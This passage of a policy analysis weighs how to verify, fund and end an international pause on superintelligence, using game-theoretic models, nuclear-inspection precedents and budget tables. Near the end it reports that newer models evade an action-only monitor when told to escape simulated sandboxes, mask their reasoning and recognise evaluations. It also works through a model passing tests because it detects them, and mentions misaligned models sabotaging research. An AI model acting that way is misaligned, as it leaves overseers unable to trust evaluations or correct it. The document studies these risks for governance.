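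The referral also led Iran to end the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily, so the IAEA saw less of the programme just as the dispute became more serious. The IAEA lost access again after June 2025, when the board found Iran in breach of its obligations and Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day. American strikes followed nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After a strike on a data centre, inspectors might similarly be unable to account for a copy of a model stored on a single drive.

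### The ladder of responses

Most discrepancies will be mistakes, so every proposed procedure starts with questions to the country involved. If the answers are poor, MIRI's Council can demand more monitoring or make the country give up some of its chips. Both measures need the agreement of the two powers.

Sanctions come next. Except in emergencies, Scher and colleagues want countries to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before they use force. A government can impose most of these without waiting for the Council, but sanctions work slowly. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than eight years before the 2015 nuclear deal, and sanctions never stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They may discourage a government that is still considering a secret project, but are unlikely to stop one that expects to finish in six months.

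Controls on chip exports harm an AI project more directly, though mainly by limiting what it can buy later. By Gan's equations, an embargo that stopped a follower's compute from growing would delay the follower by about three months if it broke out on the first day of the pause. If it broke out after two years, the delay would be less than a month, because it would already have most of the chips it needed. An embargo would delay a country with its own chip factories even less.

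The other parties could also threaten to resume development, but that threat is believable only if they fear losing a race more than the race itself.

The last step in MIRI's draft is what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, without asking the Council first. Its response must be proportionate, and it must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping, and take no territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a ruling against its own strike.

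The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the bombing of Iran in 2025, and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep after an American strike on China or a Chinese strike on the United States, and the draft gives no precedent for either.

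Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would consider such strikes whatever a treaty allowed, and that open rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to identify. This is a good reason to write the rules down, but it does not make striking a nuclear power an acceptable way to enforce them.

### States that stay out or leave

MIRI's draft denies countries outside the agreement large groups of AI chips and the machines that make them. Countries that join can keep using AI under supervision, and the two powers could add security guarantees. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their participation a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because those countries can't do much with AI. That may be true when the deal begins, but becomes less true as more countries acquire chips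 and expertise.

Protective Actions can also be aimed at countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues justify this with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But the article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. A strike on a non-member would be easier to defend if the agency had first offered the country membership and a fair inspection.

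A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, or disable them under supervision. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would refuse, so the rule would mainly give the other members an early and public reason to act.

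Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, they could require several countries to renew every chip's licence, or place important data centres in other countries.

### Compute that a rival can destroy

Plan A relies on two of these options. Under what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, new chips work only while they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could stop sending codes or send troops to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before they could be captured. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan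 to change the ending*, he contrasts this with firing missiles at data centres near Washington, which could easily start a world war.

The plan needs such a mechanism because compute keeps growing under it. Forethought calculates that the world's stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year when the deal began would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). If the rivals destroyed all the compute built since the deal, the process would return to roughly its original speed.

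They would have to act quickly, though. Forethought points out that a government planning to cheat could disable the switches, send soldiers to guard its foreign data centres, and copy its best model elsewhere before the attack. Adding a third power would also be hard. If Europe put some data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's, the United States could not stop a European breakout without China's help.

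Even a government that could destroy the compute might choose not to, for fear of retaliation. That fear prevents the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it protects the cheater, because the attack is the punishment for cheating. The loss would also extend well beyond data centres. Forethought argues that the two sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, and that by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

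China might have the least reason to go through with mutual destruction. In the scenario, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040. But both countries store their chips from before the deal out of each other's reach, and the United States has ten times as many of those. Mutual destruction would leave only the stored chips, so China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States.

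Gan's game gives a rough idea of when a government would accept the loss. Pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country, which is 1.5 more than racing. Suppose the government would otherwise race if the alarm proved true and keep pausing if it proved false. Then:

highest acceptable loss = 1.5 × chance that the alarm is true × chance that destruction restores the pause

If the alarm is 90% likely to be true and destruction is 90% likely to work, the government would sacrifice up to 1.2, about half the value of the pause. If the alarm is 25% likely to be true, like the intelligence tip in the earlier example, and destruction is 50% likely to work, the government would sacrifice at most 0.19, less than 8% of that value. A rival could therefore get away with a breakout that looked ambiguous.

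Kokotajlo wants the losses to be heavy, so that no country destroys compute over a tariff dispute. He accepts that a future American president could go ahead with superintelligence, betting that other countries would not carry out their threat, and that they might let it happen if the alignment work looked promising. He thinks the world would still have gained several years of slower and more public research. He also says that stopping data centre construction and letting algorithms improve instead would be a reasonable alternative. He prefers Plan A's version partly because countries can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm.

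For an agency enforcing a full pause, a cap on chips seems better than a growing stock that everyone must be ready to destroy. The switches could still be useful for existing chips.

### Brakes that do not depend on trust

A government that hesitates for a few days may lose its chance to respond, so some proposals settle part of the decision in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs and on what each will slow or pause when they appear. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. The two countries would need only to agree on which catastrophes to avoid and to make cheating risky enough that complying is the better choice, even if they don't share values or believe each other's promises.

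Forethought raises the more drastic possibility of having reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous, because nobody could stop the attack while inspectors checked the evidence. A country that knew about the system might strike first to protect its own data centres.

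The critic of Plan A argues that false alarms are a serious problem for AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. Evidence of an AI breakout might instead come from a panel of quarrelling experts who conclude that something dangerous has probably begun. Leaders would also worry about misuse of the power to destroy everyone's compute. China might use it because its economy depended on AI less than America's did, or an unstable president might use it for no good reason.

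It would be safer to automate only penalties that the parties can reverse. If a country missed the deadline for explaining a suspicious site, or refused to admit inspectors within 24 hours, its rival could withhold the codes for a fixed share of the country's chips until the country complied. Both triggers are easy to observe and require no judgment about how dangerous an experiment is. A data centre wrongly shut down for six days would lose less than 2% of its output for the year, and the treaty could entitle the owner to compensation. The treaty could also limit the number of shutdowns to prevent harassment, as MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

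## Dividing money between inspections, intelligence and alignment research

Inspectors, intelligence analysts and alignment researchers would all need money from the same governments. International inspection has been cheap so far. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million (about $190 million) of the nuclear agency's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a total budget of €83 million a year. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty runs some 300 monitoring stations worldwide on about $130 million a year.

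Members pay even these sums late. When the IAEA presented its accounts for 2025, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the contributions it had requested for that year. The EU called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) blames the richest members. The United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, and both increasingly pay late. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

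The chemical weapons inspectors are missing a quarter of their budget, mostly because of the United States, and may have to pause destroying munitions in Syria, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Washington still seems to see some value in such work. The State Department credits the two agencies concerned with directly advancing American security, as Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*.

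The IAEA's members have also agreed to freeze its budget in euros, so inflation will take €51 million out of two years' plans. Another €159.4 million of the operational work planned for 2026 has no regular funding. The EU complained in May 2026 that repeated freezes are real cuts, while the amount of nuclear material to inspect keeps growing. A freeze would hurt an AI agency much sooner, because in Gan's main case the monitoring needed to deter a breakout doubles in the first two years of a pause.

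### What an AI agency might cost

Plan A's monitoring would cost far more than nuclear inspections. A summary of Kokotajlo's interview, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and says that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects the world to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year. At that rate, companies would hardly notice the added cost, but it would total $1 billion to $10 billion a year, or roughly five to fifty times what the IAEA spends on verification.

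This estimate could easily be too low. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not exist yet. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though one of its schemes requires them to build and install special hardware. A full pause with a cap on chips would also end most construction, so the agency would mainly be paying to refit old buildings, and a percentage of the cost of new ones is a poor guide to that expense.

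Spending on alignment research is harder to establish. A 2024 forum post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, put spending on AI safety at $0.1 to $0.2 billion a year, when four technology companies were spending $235 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI. The safety figure must be out of date. If each of the roughly 100 technical employees whom Anthropic recently moved to safety and related projects costs $1 million a year, together they cost as much as the lower end of the estimate. A few billion dollars a year would still transform the field, and Plan A would spend about that much on monitoring.

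### How many months each use buys

One way to compare spending on inspections, intelligence and alignment research is by how much longer each would make the agreement last. In Gan's game, both countries would keep the main agreement until month 18.9.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which both would keep the agreement | Months gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 | +12.9 |
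| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins | |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 | −4.1 |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 | −8.0 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, and responding takes two months | 25.4 | +6.5 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 | +6.6 |

The figure of 31.8 is low only because Gan's 36-month pause is nearly over by then, and a cheater has too little time left to catch up. In a longer pause, the end would come near month 37 under Gan's equations.

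Buying more inspections at the same price doesn't make the agreement last longer in this game, because the agreement ends when the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive. Money helps if it makes each finding cheaper. The agency should therefore probably spend first on developing cheaper ways to monitor, such as adapting data centres so that their chips cannot train large models together, or building a site where both governments would let inspectors re-run jobs.

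A faster response is also worth paying for, because the agency would have to cut the cost of monitoring by about 15% to make up for a one-month delay. But in Gan's game, a quick response means that the leader restarts its own programme. A country that has moved its best researchers to alignment cannot do that quickly unless it keeps a team ready to resume the work.

### Safety research as part of the deal

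In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require both countries to do the same safety research and let inspectors check that they do. This requirement would end if either country broke the pause, so it would make keeping the pause safer without making cheating any less dangerous.

In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32%. Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk that the game assigns to a joint pause:

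0.932 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.6

Pausing is now worth 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5. This small increase makes a breakout less tempting and raises the amount that both countries will pay for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A 21% fall in the price of monitoring would have the same effect. Each further percentage point off the risk extends the agreement by about two months.

Inspecting the research also costs money, but Gan finds that the countries are still better off if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. That seems achievable if the same inspectors do both jobs in the same buildings. Deciding what counts as safety research is harder, since a method for finding out why a model fails can also help somebody build a better one. Gan's other paper lists what a regulator would have to observe under such a rule, including whether the compute set aside for safety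 is really used for safety research, which can't be determined by counting chips.

### Unpaid bills, in months

Both countries in the game pay for monitoring in advance, but real countries might not. Suppose they set the budget at the most they are willing to pay, and the agency's findings are proportional to the money it receives. If a quarter of the budget is missing, as at the chemical weapons inspectorate, the agency can deter a breakout only until about month 10. If a third is missing, deterrence ends before month 6.

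If the agency's budget were only just enough to deter cheating, the first late contribution would make cheating worthwhile. Potential cheaters would probably know about the shortfall, because international bodies usually publish their accounts.

### What a comparison in months leaves out

How much a month of the pause reduces risk depends on when it comes. With Gan's numbers, the second year of a joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, while a fourth year lowers it only from 2.3% to 1.5%. If alignment research is slower than Gan assumes, the later years help much more, and if it achieves nothing, no month of the pause helps much.

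The comparison also undervalues safety research, because it counts the research only as a reason for governments to stay in the agreement and ignores that the knowledge outlasts the pause. Gan simulates a case in which the leader pauses alone for a year and the follower continues to expert-level AI, even after the leader has reached it. The risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower keeps its own weaker programme but adopts half of what the leader learns. Giving results to a rival who has not paused could therefore be one of the best uses of a research budget, though the table lists no months for it.

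Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Gan's game leaves out the secrets that inspectors might carry home, so a method that uses few resources in the game could be one that no defence ministry would accept. It also leaves out access, which a larger inspection budget would not secure in Iran. According to Azernews' *Grossi* (2026), the IAEA cannot verify the status of any of Iran's declared nuclear material and sites except the Bushehr power plant, and will not be able to until Iran provides information and lets inspectors in.

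Nobody knows how to convert the months into dollars, because the cost of monitoring in Gan's game is not measured in money. Halving that cost might take $500 million or $50 billion of engineering, or it might be impossible.

### Why money replaces time poorly

If governments will tolerate only a short pause, an obvious idea is to spend more on research while it lasts. Gan's formula suggests that this helps less than one might hope. Half of the usual learning comes from working with existing systems and needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety:

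learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / usual share)

| Safety share, compared with usual | Learning speed | Time to learn what usually takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.0 | 24 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 20 months |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 16 months |
| 9 times | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 10 months |

In Gan's model, doubling the speed of research takes nine times the compute, while doubling the time gives twice the knowledge with no extra compute. Gan assumed that half of the research speed needs no compute and that the other half grows with the square root of compute, so these figures illustrate diminishing returns rather than measure them.

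The forum post reaches a similar answer from a guess that doubling the time doubles progress, while doubling the number of trained researchers multiplies it by only about 1.4. Extra researchers help less because some discoveries have to wait for others, and two people often try the same thing. A longer delay also lets the field train more people. If both the time and the number of researchers double, progress is about 2.8 times as great. Achieving that through spending alone, without a longer delay, would take eight times as many researchers, which the post equates to raising yearly spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

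Money may be a poor substitute for time and still be by far the easiest thing to get, and the post does not conclude that spending it is a waste. The post's guess is that doubling the time could mean delaying the big companies by ten years, which would cost them $5 trillion and which they would fight very hard. Another $1.4 billion a year is less than 0.2% of the American military budget. These dollar figures are very rough, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it.

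In both models, the length of the pause and the amount of alignment research funded also multiply each other's value. A researcher hired at the start of a five-year pause contributes five years of work, while one hired for a six-month pause has time for little more than reading the literature. A pause would also make hiring easier, because many researchers at the leading companies would need new work, so the agency should have money ready for their salaries.

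Both estimates assume that people, or a fixed share of chips, do the work. If AI systems could do alignment research reliably, a budget could buy the equivalent of a million extra researchers in an afternoon. Long experiments would still take time, and people would still have to check the results.

### Three budgets and three possible worlds

The agency has to divide its money before it knows whether alignment research is productive or whether anyone is cheating. Minimax regret is one way to think about this choice. The following numbers are illustrative.

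Suppose three budgets each put 60% of the money into a different use and 20% into each of the other two. Raising the research share from 20% to 60% makes learning 1.37 times as fast, by Gan's formula. Raising the inspection share by the same amount makes each finding a fifth cheaper, which extends the pause from 19 months to 25. If there is a covert project, the chance of a timely tip is 80% with the larger intelligence share and 50% with the smaller one. Inspectors then confirm the tip 90% of the time with the larger inspection share and 60% of the time with the smaller one. A confirmed tip stops the project, and the pause lasts its full length. If the project is not stopped, the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

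Research is twice as effective as Gan assumes in the world with productive research, a quarter as effective in the world with weak research, and as effective as Gan assumes in the world with a covert project. Each cell gives the risk of catastrophe, followed by the regret in brackets. Regret is how many percentage points lower the risk would have been under the best budget for that world.

| Budget weighted to | Research productive | Research weak | Covert project under way | Worst regret |
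|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 3.2% (0.7) | 57.5% (1.2) | 48.9% (0) | 1.2 |
| Intelligence | 6.4% (3.9) | 61.6% (5.3) | 51.2% (2.3) | 5.3 |
| Research | 2.5% (0) | 56.3% (0) | 57.1% (8.2) | 8.2 |

The inspection budget has the smallest maximum regret. It never does much worse than the best alternative, because 25 months of ordinary research are worth nearly as much as 19 months of well-funded research, and because tips are of little use when nobody can check them.

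This result isn't robust enough to take to a finance ministry, since changing any one of the main assumptions can overturn it. If inspection money doesn't lengthen the pause, the inspection and intelligence budgets tie at 5.3 points, with the research budget just behind at 5.9. If a poorly funded intelligence effort has less than about a 35% chance of producing a tip, the intelligence budget is best. If research speed grows with the square root of funding, as the forum post assumes, tripling the money speeds up research 1.73 times, and the inspection and research budgets tie. If returns to research are higher than that, the research budget is best.

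The results also depend on which budgets are compared. Suppose the agency splits 80% of its money equally between inspections and intelligence, which gives a 70% chance of a tip, an 80% chance of confirming it and a pause of 22 months. The risk with a covert project falls to 44.6%, well below the risk under the other three budgets. The worst regret of this mixed budget is about 3 points, and that of the inspection budget rises to about 4 because it is now compared with a better alternative. An agency should therefore be wary of any budget that underfunds either inspections or intelligence, and should spend money early on finding out which of these assumptions is wrong.

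Governments already pay for much of the intelligence the agency would need. The United States alone spends around $100 billion a year on intelligence of all kinds, and the agency's budget would not noticeably improve American satellite surveillance. The agency's own intelligence money would be most useful for hiring analysts to check tips and follow chip records, and for protecting whistleblowers.

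### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the United States and China to split the bill, since they have the most chips and the most to fear from each other. But either could then stop paying. MIRI's draft gives control of the budget to a council on which each power has a veto, so a government that wanted fewer inspections could hold up the next budget and blame its legislature instead of refusing inspections outright.

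Gan's game gives a good reason to spread the cost of monitoring. In the game, the agreement lasts as long as monitoring is worth what each of the two powers pays for it. If the rest of the world paid half, the effect would be the same as halving the cost, and the agreement would last until at least month 31.8 instead of 18.9. The United States and China already pay less than half of the IAEA's costs. Europe, India and Japan have a reason to contribute, because they would also suffer the catastrophe if the pause failed. They would rightly expect votes in return.

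A reserve would protect the agency against late payers. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed a working fund of a twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, and the EU supports it. Members owed more than three times that amount at the end of 2025. An AI agency would need closer to a full year's spending, paid in before the pause begins, because a political dispute can easily outlast one month and the agency cannot stop monitoring in the meantime.

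The agency could also charge the owners of chips directly. A fee of $100 a year on each of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips would raise about $2 billion a year, more than ten times what the IAEA spends on verification. The fee would be small compared with the price of a chip, since a single H100 costs around $30,000. The agency would already have a register of the chips, so it would know whom to bill. A government could still forbid its companies to pay, but it would have to do so openly, whereas a government's own unpaid contribution can look like an oversight for years.

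Voluntary contributions are a worse source of money. The EU says the IAEA relies on them too heavily for its nuclear security work. Donors tend to choose what they fund, and a donor that pays for inspections of a rival may give less for inspections of itself.

### Whether the funder should judge the research

The agency would be a poor choice to judge whether the alignment research it funded has worked. After spending ten years and several billion dollars on a group of methods, it will want to announce that they work. It may also want to announce that they don't, because its staff would lose their jobs if the pause ended. Outsiders could not rely on these motives to cancel out.

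The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened regulation. The IAEA still does both. Its budget includes €47.7 million for nuclear power and science alongside the money for verification, and in the budget's opening the director general expresses satisfaction at the growing interest in atomic energy. This has worked tolerably well because inspectors who weigh uranium are not judging the agency's other programmes. An agency that both funded alignment research and assessed it would be judging its own programme.

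The agency could fund alignment research and leave the assessment to a separate body, whose fixed budget wouldn't depend on whether the pause continues. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on monthly risk already relies on outside assessors to estimate the danger. But they would have little evidence to use, because research productivity is so hard to measure.

The other difficulty is that very few people could do the job, and most of them would have received money from the agency or worked for one of the companies. Each should be barred only from judging methods that they or their employers developed, since barring them all would leave a panel that could not follow the work. American and Chinese teams should also try to break each other's results. The assessors should pay these teams for every serious fault they find, and publish the failed attempts as well. A method that hundreds of well-paid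 people had tried and failed to break would deserve some trust, though none of them could have tested it on a superintelligence.

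## Deciding that the pause can end

Even independent and well-paid assessors need criteria for ending the pause. Scher and colleagues offer only a short list of possible exit conditions for MIRI's draft. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems, and experts should agree that alignment methods work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored project should be ready to develop superintelligence cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and international stability.

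Each added condition makes an endless pause more likely. If the world has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions within ten years, it has a 41% chance of meeting them all. With seven conditions, the chance is 21%.

### What the agency could measure

Predictions would make a better record than a count of solved problems, which researchers could easily inflate by choosing easy ones. The draft allows training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP and lets the agency test the resulting models. Researchers could develop a method on a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, publish a prediction of how it will work on one trained with a hundred times as much, and let the agency check. After 29 independent trials without a failure, the agency could be 95% confident that the method fails in less than 10% of such cases. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

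However, all of those trials would involve models below the ceiling. Nobody trains a stronger model during a full pause, so the record cannot cover the move to models above the ceiling, which is the step that matters most. The draft allows larger runs for safety evaluations. These would extend the record a little, but they would require building some of the systems that the pause is meant to prevent.

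Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The agency could easily poll scientists, but the results would be hard to interpret. It would have to decide who counts as a scientist, and experts who all rely on the same tests can all make the same mistake. The agency would learn more from asking each dissenter to name an experiment that would change their mind, and then funding it, than from a poll.

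Controls on misuse are the easiest condition to check. The agency could hire teams to try to steal a model's weights, buy untracked chips or get a model to help with a weapon, and count how often they succeed. These tests would cover only existing models, though, and a stronger one might find a way around the controls that no team had thought of.

Inspectors could confirm who works at the joint project and which chips they use. But to judge how cautious the project is, they would have to read its safety case, a structured argument that the next system is safe enough to build. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why this is harder between rivals than within one country. A national regulator can read a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, as aviation authorities do when they certify aircraft they do not build. But the United States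 would assume that anything it showed to an international panel would soon reach Beijing and could help a covert project there. A joint project avoids this problem by sharing the secrets from the start. But the leading country then gives up its lead, and the same body may both build the system and approve it.

### How far today's evidence falls short

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public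 version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is not a reason to end a pause, because limited capability is the one safeguard that is certain to disappear once development resumes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that some of the evidence is getting worse. Assessors often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute says that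 other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not necessarily change how a model behaves. But suppose, as a bad case, that a dangerous model fails 80% of tests when it suspects nothing and none when it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of cases, it would fail only 3.2% of tests. An assessor who initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50% would still put it at 49% after the model passed a test. If the model never suspected a test, one pass would lower the chance to 17%.

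A pause would help with some of this by giving assessors years to study the same models. They now get a few months with each model before a stronger one replaces it. The extra time might be enough to develop tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, though this is not guaranteed.

### Ending too soon and never ending

The agency could end the pause while superintelligence is still too dangerous, or keep it going after waiting has stopped being worthwhile. The decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A verdict like METR's, that the risk is probably low but nobody can rule out misalignment, would keep the pause in place if developers had to prove that their systems were safe, but would end it if critics had to prove danger.

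Regulators of other technologies require developers to prove safety to a high standard. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping each company's risk at about 1% a month, which it admits is enormously high.

Carlsmith argues that very strict standards, such as a formal proof of safety, can still be a mistake, because other dangers continue while the world waits. With the earlier illustrative figures (a 0.1% chance each year that something else ends civilisation, and an AI risk that falls by a tenth each year), cutting AI risk from 1% to 0.1% would take 22 years. Over that time, the risk from everything else would add up to about 2.2 percentage points, more than the 0.9 points removed from AI risk.

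That is a good argument against demanding near-certainty if the 1% estimate is reliable, but today's estimates aren't. If the true risk were 10%, the next year of research would reduce it by one percentage point, which is ten times the harm from waiting in this example. An agency with poor tests therefore has a reason to set a stricter standard than this calculation implies, and to relax it as the tests improve.

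The standard should also depend on how well the pause is working. If covert projects added two percentage points of danger a year, then in the same example waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk of resuming had fallen to about 21%, instead of 1%. Carlsmith says more generally that standards might have to change if unapproved projects are catching up. But a government that wanted an early restart could then bring one about by appearing to cheat.

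The voting rule has a similar effect. The vetoes in MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China prolong the pause. The next table compares this rule with others, assuming, for illustration, that each member votes independently once a year, with an 80% chance of voting to resume if that is safe and a 10% chance if it is not.

| Votes needed to end the pause | Ends at the first review if resuming is safe | Ends at the first review if it is dangerous | Ends within ten reviews if it stays dangerous |
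|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 88% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 10% |
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | Below 0.01% | 0.03% |
| All 15 | 3.5% | Almost never | Almost never |

Repeated reviews are a reason to prefer a strict voting rule, because a safe restart that is voted down one year can pass the next, while a mistaken vote to resume may be impossible to undo. Requiring both of two members to agree delays a safe restart by only about seven months on average, but requiring all 15 to agree delays it by 27 years.

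The majority of 15 would be almost always right only if its members judged independently. They would all read the same test results, so a model that had cheated on the test would mislead most of them at once. Governments would also vote in their own interests. A country that expected to lose the race after the restart could keep calling the evidence insufficient, or exchange its vote for a trade deal.

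Overly strict conditions for ending the pause may also cause it to collapse. A government that sees no realistic way to meet them has a reason to leave the agreement, and others would probably follow. This can lead to the uncontrolled restart that the conditions were meant to prevent.

### When events force the decision

Leaders may have to decide whether to end the pause long before anyone meets the conditions for ending it. Suppose American intelligence suspects a covert Chinese project to build superintelligence. The president can keep the pause and risk the project succeeding, or abandon the agreement and try to build it first.

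Carlsmith gives a simple example that fits this choice. If a country builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Let s be the chance that the suspected project exists and will succeed if the pause continues. Then:

chance of extinction if the country keeps waiting = 10% + 50% × s

This is below 50% as long as s is below 80%. A president who cared only about survival should therefore keep the pause unless almost certain that the project was real and would succeed. A tip that is 25% likely to be right would be far too uncertain to justify ending the pause.

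The answer changes if the president also cares who leads the world afterwards. Suppose a surviving world led by the president's own country is worth 1, a shared one 0.75 and one led by the rival 0.5. Abandoning the pause is then the better choice once s passes 37%. If a world led by the rival is worth nothing and a shared one is worth 0.5, the president would abandon the pause even without a covert project. Governments that fear each other's victory nearly as much as extinction would therefore make poor partners for a long pause, however good the inspections are.

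The example also assumes that the country would win if it raced, which is far from certain against a project with a head start, and it leaves out better choices. The country could demand an inspection or act to stop the project. The two governments could also restart early together, in monitored facilities. If a joint restart carried a 30% risk and finished before the covert project, it would be safer than waiting once s passed 40%, and always safer than racing alone. The governments could do this at short notice only if the agreement already specified where the work would happen, who would be in charge and which safety methods everyone would use.

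### Compute built up during the pause

Whether the restart is planned or forced, it may be much faster than the progress that the pause interrupted. If companies pause at the start of Gan's 18-month period while their compute goes on doubling every six months, then by Gan's equations the same progress after the restart takes:

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(years of pause)) months

| Length of the pause | Time needed after the restart at full speed | With only 5% of compute for capability research |
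|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 33 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 23.5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 15.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 2.9 months |

The middle column assumes that half of compute goes to capability research, as usual. If compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, the last figure in that column would be about three months instead of one. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would shorten all of these times.

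METR's review appeared about three months after the date whose risks it assessed. If AI development restarted after a five-year pause and a similar review began that day, it would appear two months after AI had passed the level of top experts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the world would have had no chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between. Safety knowledge gained during the pause would still help, but nobody would have time to notice if some of it no longer worked.

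### Limits on the pace

Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause after which the old race resumes. He would keep the restraints in place and require new approval at each level of capability. This would also help fill the gap in the alignment record, because each approved step would show whether the methods had carried over to a stronger system. The last step, to a system that could overpower the people testing it, would still be dangerous.

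The AI Futures Project describes several ways to control the pace of AI development between approvals. It wrote them for American companies but thinks they would work internationally with stronger verification. One option sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. The rules would also forbid a company to train on its customers' data or buy data that other AI systems had generated, so that it couldn't use its customers to produce training data.

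Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could read. The group would start with a share of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused it, and raise the share once the system worked.

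Another option is to let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most. It also delays any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would often get a new model before the company could use it for research, which would give society some warning.

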